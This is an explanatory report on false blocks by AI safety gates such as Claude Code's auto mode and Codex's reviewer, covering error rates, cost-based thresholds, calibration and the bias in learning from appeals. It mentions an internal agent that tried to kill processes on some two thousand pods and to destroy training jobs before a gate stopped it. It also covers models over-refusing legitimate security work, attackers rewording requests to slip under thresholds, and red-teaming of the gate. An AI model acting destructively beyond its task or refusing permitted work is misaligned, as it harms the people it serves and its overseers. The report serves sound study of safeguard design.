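# False positives in AI safeguards: what over-blocking costs, how it is measured, and whether human feedback can reduce it

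## What a safety gate does and the two ways it can be wrong

Many companies that run AI systems now add a second model whose only job is to allow or block what it checks. It may check a user's request, the main model's reply, or an action that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools, for instance to run commands) is about to take. Developers call this second model a guardrail, a safety classifier or a reviewer. In this report, a "gate" is any model that decides whether to let something through before it takes effect.

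Gates sometimes block things they should allow. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a gate checks the agent's riskier commands. If a developer asks the agent to push finished code to another of the company's own repositories, the gate may block the push because its default settings treat only the repository in use as trusted. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode lists pushing to one's own repositories among "the most common false positives". In June 2026 Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that a session containing only the word "hello!" had set off the gate on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, and that a weaker model had taken over. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) also quoted an immunologist who complained that the word "cancer" counted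 as a biosecurity risk.

### Where the gate sits

The gate that stopped "hello!" is a content gate, which sits between the user and the main model and checks what the user asks or what the model writes. DeepLearning.AI's account of Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, describes classifiers that screened each prompt before the model received it. If a prompt was flagged, Fable 5 never received it, and either a less capable model answered instead, which is called a fallback, or the system refused. A content gate can also intervene after the reply has started, and Anthropic bills the two cases differently. If users turn off automatic fallback, the conversation pauses instead, and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

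An action gate sits further along, between an agent and the files, servers and accounts it can change. Until recently the user did this job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or modify files, often without paying close attention. Auto mode hands that decision to a classifier. Most actions never reach it, because reading, searching and editing files inside the project are allowed automatically. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its fast first pass answers only yes or no and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". A slower second pass, with written reasoning, rechecks whatever the first flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the standard setting for new sessions on several paid plans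 from August.

OpenAI has built a similar gate for its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex may work freely, and a reviewer agent that decides whether to allow each request to act outside it.

The two action gates receive different information, which affects false blocks. OpenAI's reviewer gets a compact transcript that includes the results of the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the commands' results. Anthropic withholds the prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some evidence that an action is legitimate. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier cannot tell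 whether the agent found the number or made it up, so a legitimate action may look like a guess.

Action gates and content gates also differ in what happens after a block. Both action gates tell the agent why they denied the action, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex interrupts the work after three in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. A false block of an action may therefore only make the agent find another way, whereas a false block by a content gate leaves the user with a weaker answer or none.

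### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

The vocabulary comes from testing, where a "positive" result means that the test found what it was looking for. A gate looks for harm, so "positive" means "blocked", however odd that sounds to the person blocked. A false positive, or false block, is an acceptable item that the gate blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it allows. Suppose 10,000 requests reach a gate in a day (the counts are invented):

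| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 198 (false blocks) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

In this example, the false-block rate is the share of acceptable items that the gate blocks (198 of 9,900, or 2%). The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it allows (10 of 100, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all arriving items that are harmful (1%). Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful (90 of 288, or about 31%).

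A gate with a 2% false-block rate can thus be wrong in more than two thirds of its blocks. There is no contradiction in this. Acceptable requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group outweighs a large share of a small one. With a base rate b, a false-block rate f and a miss rate m,

precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

With the same two error rates, the gate's precision would rise to 83% if one request in ten were harmful and fall to about 4% if one in a thousand were. We therefore learn little about a gate from its precision unless we also know the base rate.

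The choice of denominator can also mislead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The denial rate is about 1% of reviewed actions, but 0.07% of all actions. Neither figure is a false-block rate, since some of the seven denials may have been right.

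Many gates estimate the probability that an item is harmful and block it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more acceptable items. A gate that outputs only yes or no has no visible threshold, but changing its instructions can have the same effect. The two passes in Claude Code's auto mode receive the same material and differ only in a final instruction, and the cautious wording produces many more false blocks and fewer misses. The best threshold or wording depends on how bad each kind of error is.

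### Three complaints that sound alike

People who say that an AI system blocks too much may be describing a gate that has misapplied its own policy. For example, Anthropic presumably has no rule against greetings, so blocking one would be an error of this kind. Such errors often have a recognisable cause. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a gate that inspects each of an agent's tool calls, and includes a manual analysis of the gate's 307 false positives on benchmark examples. Benign uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of them. In another 25.7%, the agent encountered something suspicious but ultimately handled it safely. The gate was reacting to how the situation looked and giving too little weight to what the agent was authorised to do and actually did. Better training examples might correct this.

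Users may object to a block that the operator intended. For example, Anthropic says auto mode is meant to stop an agent from sharing a script through a public code-hosting page while debugging, because the user might consider the contents confidential, though many users would not. Auto mode's "hard denies", which cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, apply even if the user explicitly asks for the action. The disagreement in these cases is about how broad the policy is, so retraining the gate to follow the same policy more faithfully would only make such blocks more consistent.

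./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) shows how a block feels to the person being blocked. An engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he or she was responsible for. It found a flaw that one line would fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic runs a verification programme for people with legitimate security work, which suggests that the block was a result of the policy rather than a classifier error. That distinction was unlikely to comfort the engineer much, who objected to the programme's waiting time and its demand for identity documents.

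Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses "false positive" in two senses. It defines a false positive as a classifier firing on out-of-scope content, meaning content the policy does not set out to restrict. But it also says that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, and it calls the harmless ones among them false positives too. Many of these fall within what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which consists of requests that the operator thinks are very probably benign but blocks anyway so as to miss fewer dangerous ones. A block in the margin is false if judged by whether the request was harmful, but correct if judged by the boundary the operator chose.

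The remaining complaint is about over-refusal, in which the main model itself, rather than the gate, declines an acceptable request. Researchers have tested for this separately. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, for example, as examining refusals of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Retraining the gate does not change over-refusal, but users can seldom tell whether the gate or the model stopped them. The engineer above complained that the older model offered as a substitute also resisted the work, which could have been over-refusal or another gate. Logs also need careful reading, because Claude Code also denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict, and a tally that included such failures would count technical faults as judgements.

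### Acceptable according to whom?

To calculate any of these rates, someone must first judge whether each item is acceptable or harmful. Each recorded judgement is called a label. A false-block rate is meaningless without labels, or if the standard behind them is unstated.

One possible standard is a written policy that determines which requests an agent should carry out. Hashemi Rad and colleagues use this standard in their benchmark, which tests whether customer-service agents can resist manipulation and still do legitimate work. Each attack is an attempt to make the agent do something its policy expressly forbids, such as sending a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address without prior approval. Each matching benign task involves something similar that the policy permits, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account.

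Trębacz and colleagues instead used the user's consent as their standard, and measured how often the reviewer accepted actions that users had approved. This standard is easy to apply and close to what users want, but it depends on the quality of the approvals. Anthropic later reported a 97% approval rate in Claude Code, and took this as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex.

The two standards can give different results for the same event. For example, a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. If the user did mean the shared branches, the block is correct under the policy but a false positive by the user's standard.

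Such disagreements can change the numbers considerably. Suppose the operator in the invented example decides that half of the 198 falsely blocked requests should have been blocked after all, and changes no other label. The false-block rate drops from 2% to 1%, the miss rate drops from 10% to 5%, and precision rises from 31% to 66%, even though the gate has not changed. An announced improvement may therefore come from a better gate, a new definition of what should be blocked, or both.

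### How human judgement reaches a gate

Approvals and denials are the most plentiful source of feedback, since people produce them as they work. Anthropic built one of its test sets, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Users also give feedback when they override a denial. A Codex user can approve a recently denied action for one retry, and the reviewer takes the approval into account but may still refuse if the policy does not let users waive that kind of block. Claude Code users can retry a denied action, add a standing exception, or describe in plain language which repositories and services their organisation trusts. These steps change how the gate behaves from then on for that user or organisation, but they don't retrain it or change its decisions for anyone else.

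Complaints are a second route. A user can press a thumbs-down button or file a public bug report, like the ones Claburn found after Fable 5's release. One of those reports was about a refusal to help edit a security architect's CV. In an appeal, which is more formal, a user asks the operator to reconsider a particular block. Applying for an exemption, as the engineer was invited to do, is like an appeal but concerns the person more than the request. Complaints and appeals come almost entirely from people whom a gate has stopped, because someone who has slipped a harmful request past it has no reason to report it.

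Operators can also pay annotators to label items. If the annotators label a random sample of everything the gate allowed or blocked, called an audit sample, their labels can reveal misses as well as false blocks. Finally, experts can work on the written policy. For the biology gate on Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and sought comments from specialists inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

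Retraining means using labelled examples to adjust a model's internal numerical settings until its verdicts match the labels more closely. The operator then tests the new version on labelled items it did not train on, to see whether the improvement carries over. If the labels are wrong, the gate learns the mistakes too.

Three questions follow: what harm false blocks do, how to measure their frequency, and whether retraining on human judgements reduces them without letting more harmful requests through. Theory can work out the consequences of assumed losses and error rates, and explain why it is hard to improve a gate using its own decisions. Benchmarks provide examples with known labels, while live traffic provides the real mixture of requests, mostly unlabelled. The history of Fable 5's safeguards shows how one operator revised a gate under pressure from its users. Experiments on human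 reviewers help assess whether the labels are reliable, and retraining studies help assess whether retraining works. Older automated filters provide a longer record of what appeals and overrides achieve.

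## Theory: what a false block costs and where to set the threshold

To judge whether a gate blocks too much, we need to know how often it makes each kind of error, how much harm that error does, and whom it affects.

False blocks by action gates probably disrupt users' work the least. According to Anthropic, a false block in auto mode means a single retry. False blocks by content gates tend to be more disruptive. If a weaker fallback model answers instead, how much the user loses depends on the task. The fallback may edit a letter just as well, but fail at the analysis the user chose the stronger model for. Without a fallback, the user has to reword the request or do the work by hand.

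Some users leave after a refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates how many for 15 models, using two large collections of logged conversations. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts, so differences in what users do next are probably due to the refusal. Among the models that the method could measure precisely, a refusal cut later re-engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points in about half and had no distinguishable effect in the rest. These refusals may have come from the models themselves rather than from a separate gate.

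Users who stay may switch the gate off if they can. False blocks then reduce safety too, because a gate that is off catches nothing.

False blocks also affect some people more than others, because their legitimate work looks like misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American students defend computer networks. Language models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, and refused more often when users said they were authorised. These were the models' own refusals, but a gate that reacts to the same words would burden the same people.

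Researchers disagree about how much such burdens depend on group identity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how moderation models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and found that they performed worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of the 13 errors behind the 10.4% figure involved reclaimed slurs, and such gaps shrank towards zero when the researchers held the wording fixed. The model was apparently reacting to the words rather than to the group mentioned, so people who use those words among themselves can still be wrongly flagged.

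A miss can do far more harm than a false block. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The gate stopped it, but one miss of that kind would outweigh a great many retries. If a content gate misses something harmful, the victims may be people who have never used the system, such as the targets of a cyberattack.

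The operator sets the threshold but bears only part of the harm from false blocks and from dangerous requests that get through. A user's wasted hour costs the operator money only if the user leaves, and harm to outsiders does so only through lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity. A threshold that is optimal for the operator may therefore be too strict or too lax for everyone else.

### From costs to a threshold

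Let C_false be the cost of a false block, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular item is harmful. Blocking the item is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)C_false. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is pC_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p)C_false < pC_miss.

Adding pC_false to both sides gives C_false < p(C_false + C_miss), and so the gate should block when

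p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to about 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, and to about 0.1% if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version, in which correct decisions can have costs too (for example, someone may have to investigate a correct block). Each C is then the extra cost of a wrong decision over a right one about the same item. This reasoning is older in medicine. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) credits papers from 1959 and 1980 with the point that similar probabilities of disease can justify opposite actions.

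The rule has a built-in safety margin. If a false block costs 1 unit and a miss costs 1,000, then blocking 100 requests that each have a 1% chance of being harmful costs 99 units on average, while allowing them all costs 1,000. The gate should therefore block every one, even though each is 99% likely to be acceptable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately blocking requests that are probably benign, which the same reasoning supports.

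The margin depends on the cost ratio, which critics can dispute. C_miss should be the harm that a block would prevent, which may be much less than the harm to which the request might contribute. If a malicious user could get the same help from another model within minutes, the block prevents little. If this reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 20, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the gate should allow all 100 of those requests. Critics can also object to adding up costs across people at all. If the 99 false blocks fall mostly on the same few immunologists or security engineers, the total doesn't show that a small group bears most of the burden of protecting everyone.

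Under this rule, the gate should block more when a better fallback model lowers the cost of a false block. If that cost falls to a tenth, the threshold also falls to about a tenth of its previous value. An operator could then cause more false blocks but less total harm, so the number of false blocks is a poor measure of the harm they do.

A single threshold is right only if the costs are the same for every item. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, earns 2% on a legitimate one, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, and gains $20 by refusing a fraudster. For a payment of x dollars, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). The threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. An action gate should likewise block the deletion of a production database at a much lower probability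 of harm than the deletion of a scratch file.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a gate reviews a million agent actions, of which 100 are harmful. It misses 17% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the acceptable ones, the rates Anthropic published for auto mode in 2026. The base rate is invented and the two error rates come from different test sets, so the results are illustrative. The gate catches 83 harmful actions and blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 acceptable ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

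In 2000, Axelsson described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example was a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusive record and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be right. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does.

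The reason was that a person had to respond to the alarms. Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. A gate acts automatically, so its blocks take effect whether or not anyone trusts them. But trust matters again wherever users can override a block, because someone who has seen 49 wrong blocks for every right one has good reason to override the next without reading it.

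A gate with low precision can still be worth using. In the invented example, the gate makes about 4,000 false blocks to stop 83 harmful actions, or about 48 for each. It is better than no gate if a miss does more than 48 times as much harm as a false block. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, and each false block counts as one unit, the total harm is 100,000 units without a gate and about 21,000 with this one (17,000 from misses and 4,000 from false blocks).

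### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

A gate's curve shows the share of harmful items it catches (vertical axis) at each false-block rate (horizontal axis). A gate that allows everything sits at the bottom left, and one that blocks everything sits at the top right. Blocking at random gives the straight diagonal between them. A useful gate's curve bows above that diagonal towards the top left corner, where a gate would catch every harmful item and block nothing else. The curve usually climbs steeply at first, as the gate blocks the most obvious cases, and then flattens as the remaining harmful items become harder to tell from acceptable ones. Axelsson notes that a good curve has no dips, since an operator could always bridge a dip by choosing at random between the settings on either side of it.

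Changing the threshold moves the gate along its curve. Auto mode's two passes show roughly what this costs. According to Anthropic's tests, the cautious first pass alone would have a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Applied to the same million actions, this gives:

| | Harmful actions caught | False blocks | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
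| First pass only | 93.4 | about 85,000 | about 91,600 |
| Both passes | 83 | about 4,000 | about 21,000 |

The first pass alone catches about ten more harmful actions than both passes together, but it makes about 81,000 more false blocks. That is about 7,800 false blocks for each additional catch, which would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful action were at least 7,800 times as bad as a false block. Whether to make a threshold stricter depends on the number of false blocks per additional catch, not on the average of 48 per catch.

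To reduce both errors at once, an operator has to move the trade-off curve, and better information can do this. Suppose a gate checks 1,000 code pushes using only the command, and 10 of them would leak confidential material. Every push looks the same, with a 1% chance of harm, so the gate can either block them all, with 990 false blocks, or allow them all, with 10 misses. Now suppose the gate can also check each push's destination. The company's private repositories receive 980 of the pushes, all harmless, and public repositories receive the other 20, including all 10 leaks. Blocking only those 20 gives 10 false blocks and no misses, which no threshold could achieve using the command alone.

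Anthropic has added this kind of check to auto mode, which now looks up whether a push is going somewhere public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the gate with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened the gate, mainly by supplying more such context, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report a false-block rate for this change, so part of the improvement may have come from making the gate stricter rather than from the added context.

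More information does not always help a classifier. A perfect reasoner could ignore whatever was irrelevant, but irrelevant information may skew a real classifier's decisions. When Anthropic gave the auto mode classifier the agent's own prose and the results of its commands, it performed worse on real cases of overstepping. Removing both of these and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

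### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the items to which a gate assigns a 1% chance of harm should turn out to be harmful. Gates are often poorly calibrated. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. An overconfident model, which pushes its estimates towards 0 or 1, turns a true risk of 40% into an estimate of 22.9%. The patient falls below the threshold and is not flagged, even though the threshold was chosen carefully.

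Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single fitted number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of their decisions, because the threshold was 50% and this kind of rescaling never moves a score across 50%. At a threshold of 0.1%, the same rescaling could change many decisions. Accurate classifiers may also be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two of the strongest classifiers it compared, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates.

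A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. Developers often train and test gates on sets that are about half harmful, whereas in use only one item in 10,000 may be harmful. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that harmful and acceptable items each look the same in both settings. For a gate trained on a half-and-half set, a score of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of harm of only 0.01%. The 0.1% threshold corresponds to a score of about 91%, so an operator who set the gate to block at a score of 0.1% would block far too much.

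Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested thresholds set by taking scores at face value. They used six datasets on content moderation, agent safety and document filtering, and set limits on the share of allowed items that could be harmful (or, for filtering, the share of discarded documents that could be relevant). The thresholds broke the limit in 42% of the settings where the researchers could measure the result, once by 73 percentage points.

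The formula also treats costs as known and additive, but some are hard to estimate, and it is easy to count one twice. Elkan criticises a widely used set of loan data for measuring costs against inconsistent baselines. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting lost help as a cost of blocking and the same help as a benefit of allowing. Additivity fails when one error changes the cost of the next. In Claude Code, the third consecutive block costs more than the first because it returns the user to manual approvals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) proposes that people may read an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence. If so, ten false blocks do more damage when they all fall on one user than when they are spread across ten.

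Even an operator who cares only about safety has a reason to limit false blocks, because they can lead users to switch the gate off. Suppose the operator makes the gate in the invented example stricter, so that it catches 90 harmful actions instead of 83. If the extra false blocks lead users to switch it off for more than about 8% of actions, and those actions are as risky as the rest, the stricter gate catches fewer harmful actions than the old one.

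Attackers also reword harmful requests until they score below the threshold, so a low score is weaker evidence that a request is harmless when the sender is trying to get past the gate. In the tests that Axelsson reviewed, intrusion detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that when attackers disguised their requests, guard models' confidence was generally less reliable for prompts than for the main model's responses. Such attacks strengthen the case for a safety margin, because an attacker who can lower scores only slightly may get through nothing worse than the probably harmless requests in the margin.

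### Capping the miss rate instead

An operator could avoid weighing costs by fixing a maximum miss rate and choosing the gate with the fewest false blocks among those that meet it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) recommends it when the aim is to limit the more severe error rather than minimise total cost.

The case for capping the miss rate is strongest when a miss could be catastrophic. Without a cap, the threshold depends on C_miss, the number assigned to the harm from a miss. Nobody knows what that number should be for an engineered pandemic, and two honest analysts might differ by a factor of a thousand. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify precisely. A cap can also serve as a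 public commitment that outsiders can check. An operator under commercial pressure will find it harder to abandon than an internal estimate of C_miss, which it can quietly revise whenever users complain.

The best reply is that a cap sets a price anyway, and hides it. Write b for the base rate, f for the false-block rate and m for the miss rate, as before. The expected cost per item is (1 − b)fC_false + bmC_miss. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use the fact that, under suitable conditions, minimising f subject to a cap on m amounts to minimising f + λm for some number λ. The two procedures choose the same gate when

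C_miss / C_false = λ(1 − b)/b.

Anyone who chooses a cap therefore also chooses a cost ratio, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose the operator of the invented agent gate requires a miss rate below 10% and has only the two settings in the table. The operator must then use the first pass alone, which adds 7,800 false blocks for each additional catch. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, the same cap would add 78,000 false blocks for each additional catch. An operator who would have rejected that trade-off if asked directly has no good reason to accept it just because it follows from a round-number cap.

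The reply is convincing for most coding agents, because a company can roughly price their worst likely mistakes. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, where a calculation based on a guessed cost may only look more rigorous than a cap. A sensible compromise is to apply the cap only to catastrophic misuse, work out the price it implies, and revise the cap if that price is absurd. Even then, a low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 92%.

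Which rate the operator caps also matters. Messoudi and Mansar limit the harmful share of allowed items, which suits datasets where harm is common. If 100 in a million actions are harmful, that share is only 0.01% even without a gate, so an operator could meet a 5% limit without blocking anything. A cap on the miss rate avoids this problem but takes many harmful examples to verify. By Messoudi and Mansar's arithmetic, an operator would need 230 harmful examples without a single miss to show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. Catching all 52 real oversteps in Anthropic's test set would have shown only that a gate's miss rate was below about 4.3%.

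## Theory: why a gate cannot easily learn from its own decisions

An operator who wants to lower either error rate needs labels showing which decisions were wrong. The gate's log records every decision, but not whether it was correct. Harmful actions that the gate allowed are much more likely to be discovered than harmless ones it blocked. If the gate lets an agent delete a folder that somebody needed, the owner will probably notice and complain. But when it blocks a harmless deletion, the folder stays where it is, and nothing that happens afterwards shows that deleting it would have done no damage.

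Evidence of misses is incomplete too. A leaked password may go unused for months, and the operator of a content gate rarely learns what a user did with an answer. But a miss can cause a visible incident, whereas the only sign of a false block is the user's objection, if the user makes one. An operator who adjusts the gate after each visible incident will therefore tend to make it stricter.

### Outcomes exist only for allowed items

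Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions, which Kleinberg and colleagues also studied in 2018. Researchers can observe whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing a risk-prediction model therefore has outcomes for the released defendants but none for the jailed ones, who probably differ from them. According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

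*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 80%. Researchers take the defendants the lenient judge released and use the model to choose which of them to jail, until only 80% of that judge's original defendants remain released. They know what each of these defendants did after release, so they can compare the model's failures with the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, and the method cannot assess release rates above 90%.

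That limit is serious for gates because an operator who wants fewer false blocks is usually considering a more lenient gate, and logs from a strict gate don't show what would have followed under a more lenient one. An operator with logs from a lenient gate can work out what a stricter gate would have done, because the operator can look up what followed from each extra item the stricter gate would have blocked.

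Human decision-makers add a further complication, because a judge may notice things that never enter the record. Ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). The data may then give only a range for an algorithm's performance, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). That paper gets a single figure by assuming that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among cases with the same recorded details, those with known outcomes are typical of the rest. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of having a known outcome.

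An automatic gate meets the missing-at-random condition more easily than a judge does, because its decision depends only on material that the operator can store. But it fails the overlap condition completely. An item that scores above the threshold never gets through, so logging cannot reveal its outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the similar point that the cases people find easiest to reject never appear in the labelled data.

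### Verification bias

Medical researchers encountered a closely related problem decades ago. Doctors often order a biopsy, or some other definitive check, only if a cheaper test looks abnormal. A study of the cheaper test then has confirmed diagnoses mainly for the people the test flagged, and the resulting error is called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If we count only people who had biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and clears 35 of 60 people without cancer (58%).

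In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that works if only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. The 40 people with normal scans who had biopsies are then typical of all 400 people with normal scans. Since 5 of the 40 had cancer, about 50 of the 400 do. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer. By these estimates, the scan catches only 67 of 117 cancers (57%) but clears 350 of 383 healthy people (91%).

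If we read "abnormal" as "blocked" and "cancer" as "harmful", an operator who reviewed mostly blocked items would estimate a miss rate of 9% when the true rate was 43%, and a false-block rate of 42% when the true rate was 9%. The operator might then loosen the gate, even though its main weakness was letting harmful content through.

This mistake is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

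The correction also becomes unstable when few of the checked people with normal results turn out to be ill. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because its checks found no missed cases. Finding just one would have cut the rate to 70%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 people with definitive checks on only 10% was about as precise as a fully checked study of 100.

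Gates have the same weakness with misses, because harmful items are rare among those a good gate allows. False blocks are easier to count, because they may make up most of the blocks, in which case even a small sample will contain many of them. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive results that are correct (a gate's precision) stays unbiased if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result, but becomes biased if other information influences that choice. In appeals, users choose which blocks are checked, and they usually know something about whether the block was wrong.

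### What appeals and audits reveal about the same gate

Suppose a gate blocks 400 of 100,000 actions, and 300 of those blocked were acceptable. Users appeal 20% of the wrong blocks and 5% of the right ones, and reviewers judge every appeal correctly. The operator also has reviewers check a random sample of 40 of the 400 blocks.

| | All blocks | Appealed blocks | Random audit (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
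| Acceptable | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| Harmful | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Share acceptable | 75% | 92% | 75% |

The appeals overstate the share of blocks that were wrong but understate the number of wrong blocks, since only 60 of the 300 were appealed. They are also a poor way to track changes over time. If wrongly blocked users lost patience and appealed only 5% of the time, while people with bad intentions appealed 20% of the time, the share of appeals involving wrong blocks would fall to 43% (15 of 35), and the gate would seem to have improved greatly even though it had not changed.

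The audit avoids this because the operator, rather than the user, determines each block's chance of review. Every block has a one-in-ten chance, so each reviewed block represents ten. If 30 of the 40 prove acceptable, the estimate is 300, with a standard error of 400√(0.75 × 0.25/40), or about 27 (26 if we allow for the sample being a tenth of the whole). Most such audits would give a figure between about 250 and 350. The appeals imply a figure of 92% of 400, or 369, which is more than two standard errors too high.

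Counting each reviewed item as one divided by its chance of review is called inverse-probability weighting. It also works when the chances differ, as long as the operator knows them and none is zero. It cannot correct the appeals data, because nobody knows how likely each user was to appeal. If the operator assumed that everyone appealed at the average rate of 65 in 400, the weighted estimate would be 369 again.

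To find misses, the operator must also audit allowed actions. Suppose 20 of the 99,600 allowed actions were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would have about an 18% chance of including any of them. The operator could instead review a larger share of the risky-looking actions, for example 200 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 200 of the other 98,600. Each reviewed action from the lower-scoring group would then represent 493. The sample from that group would usually contain no misses, but if it contained one, the estimated number of misses would jump by 493. Cronin and Vickers found this instability, and weighting does not remove it.

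### Learning from allowed items alone

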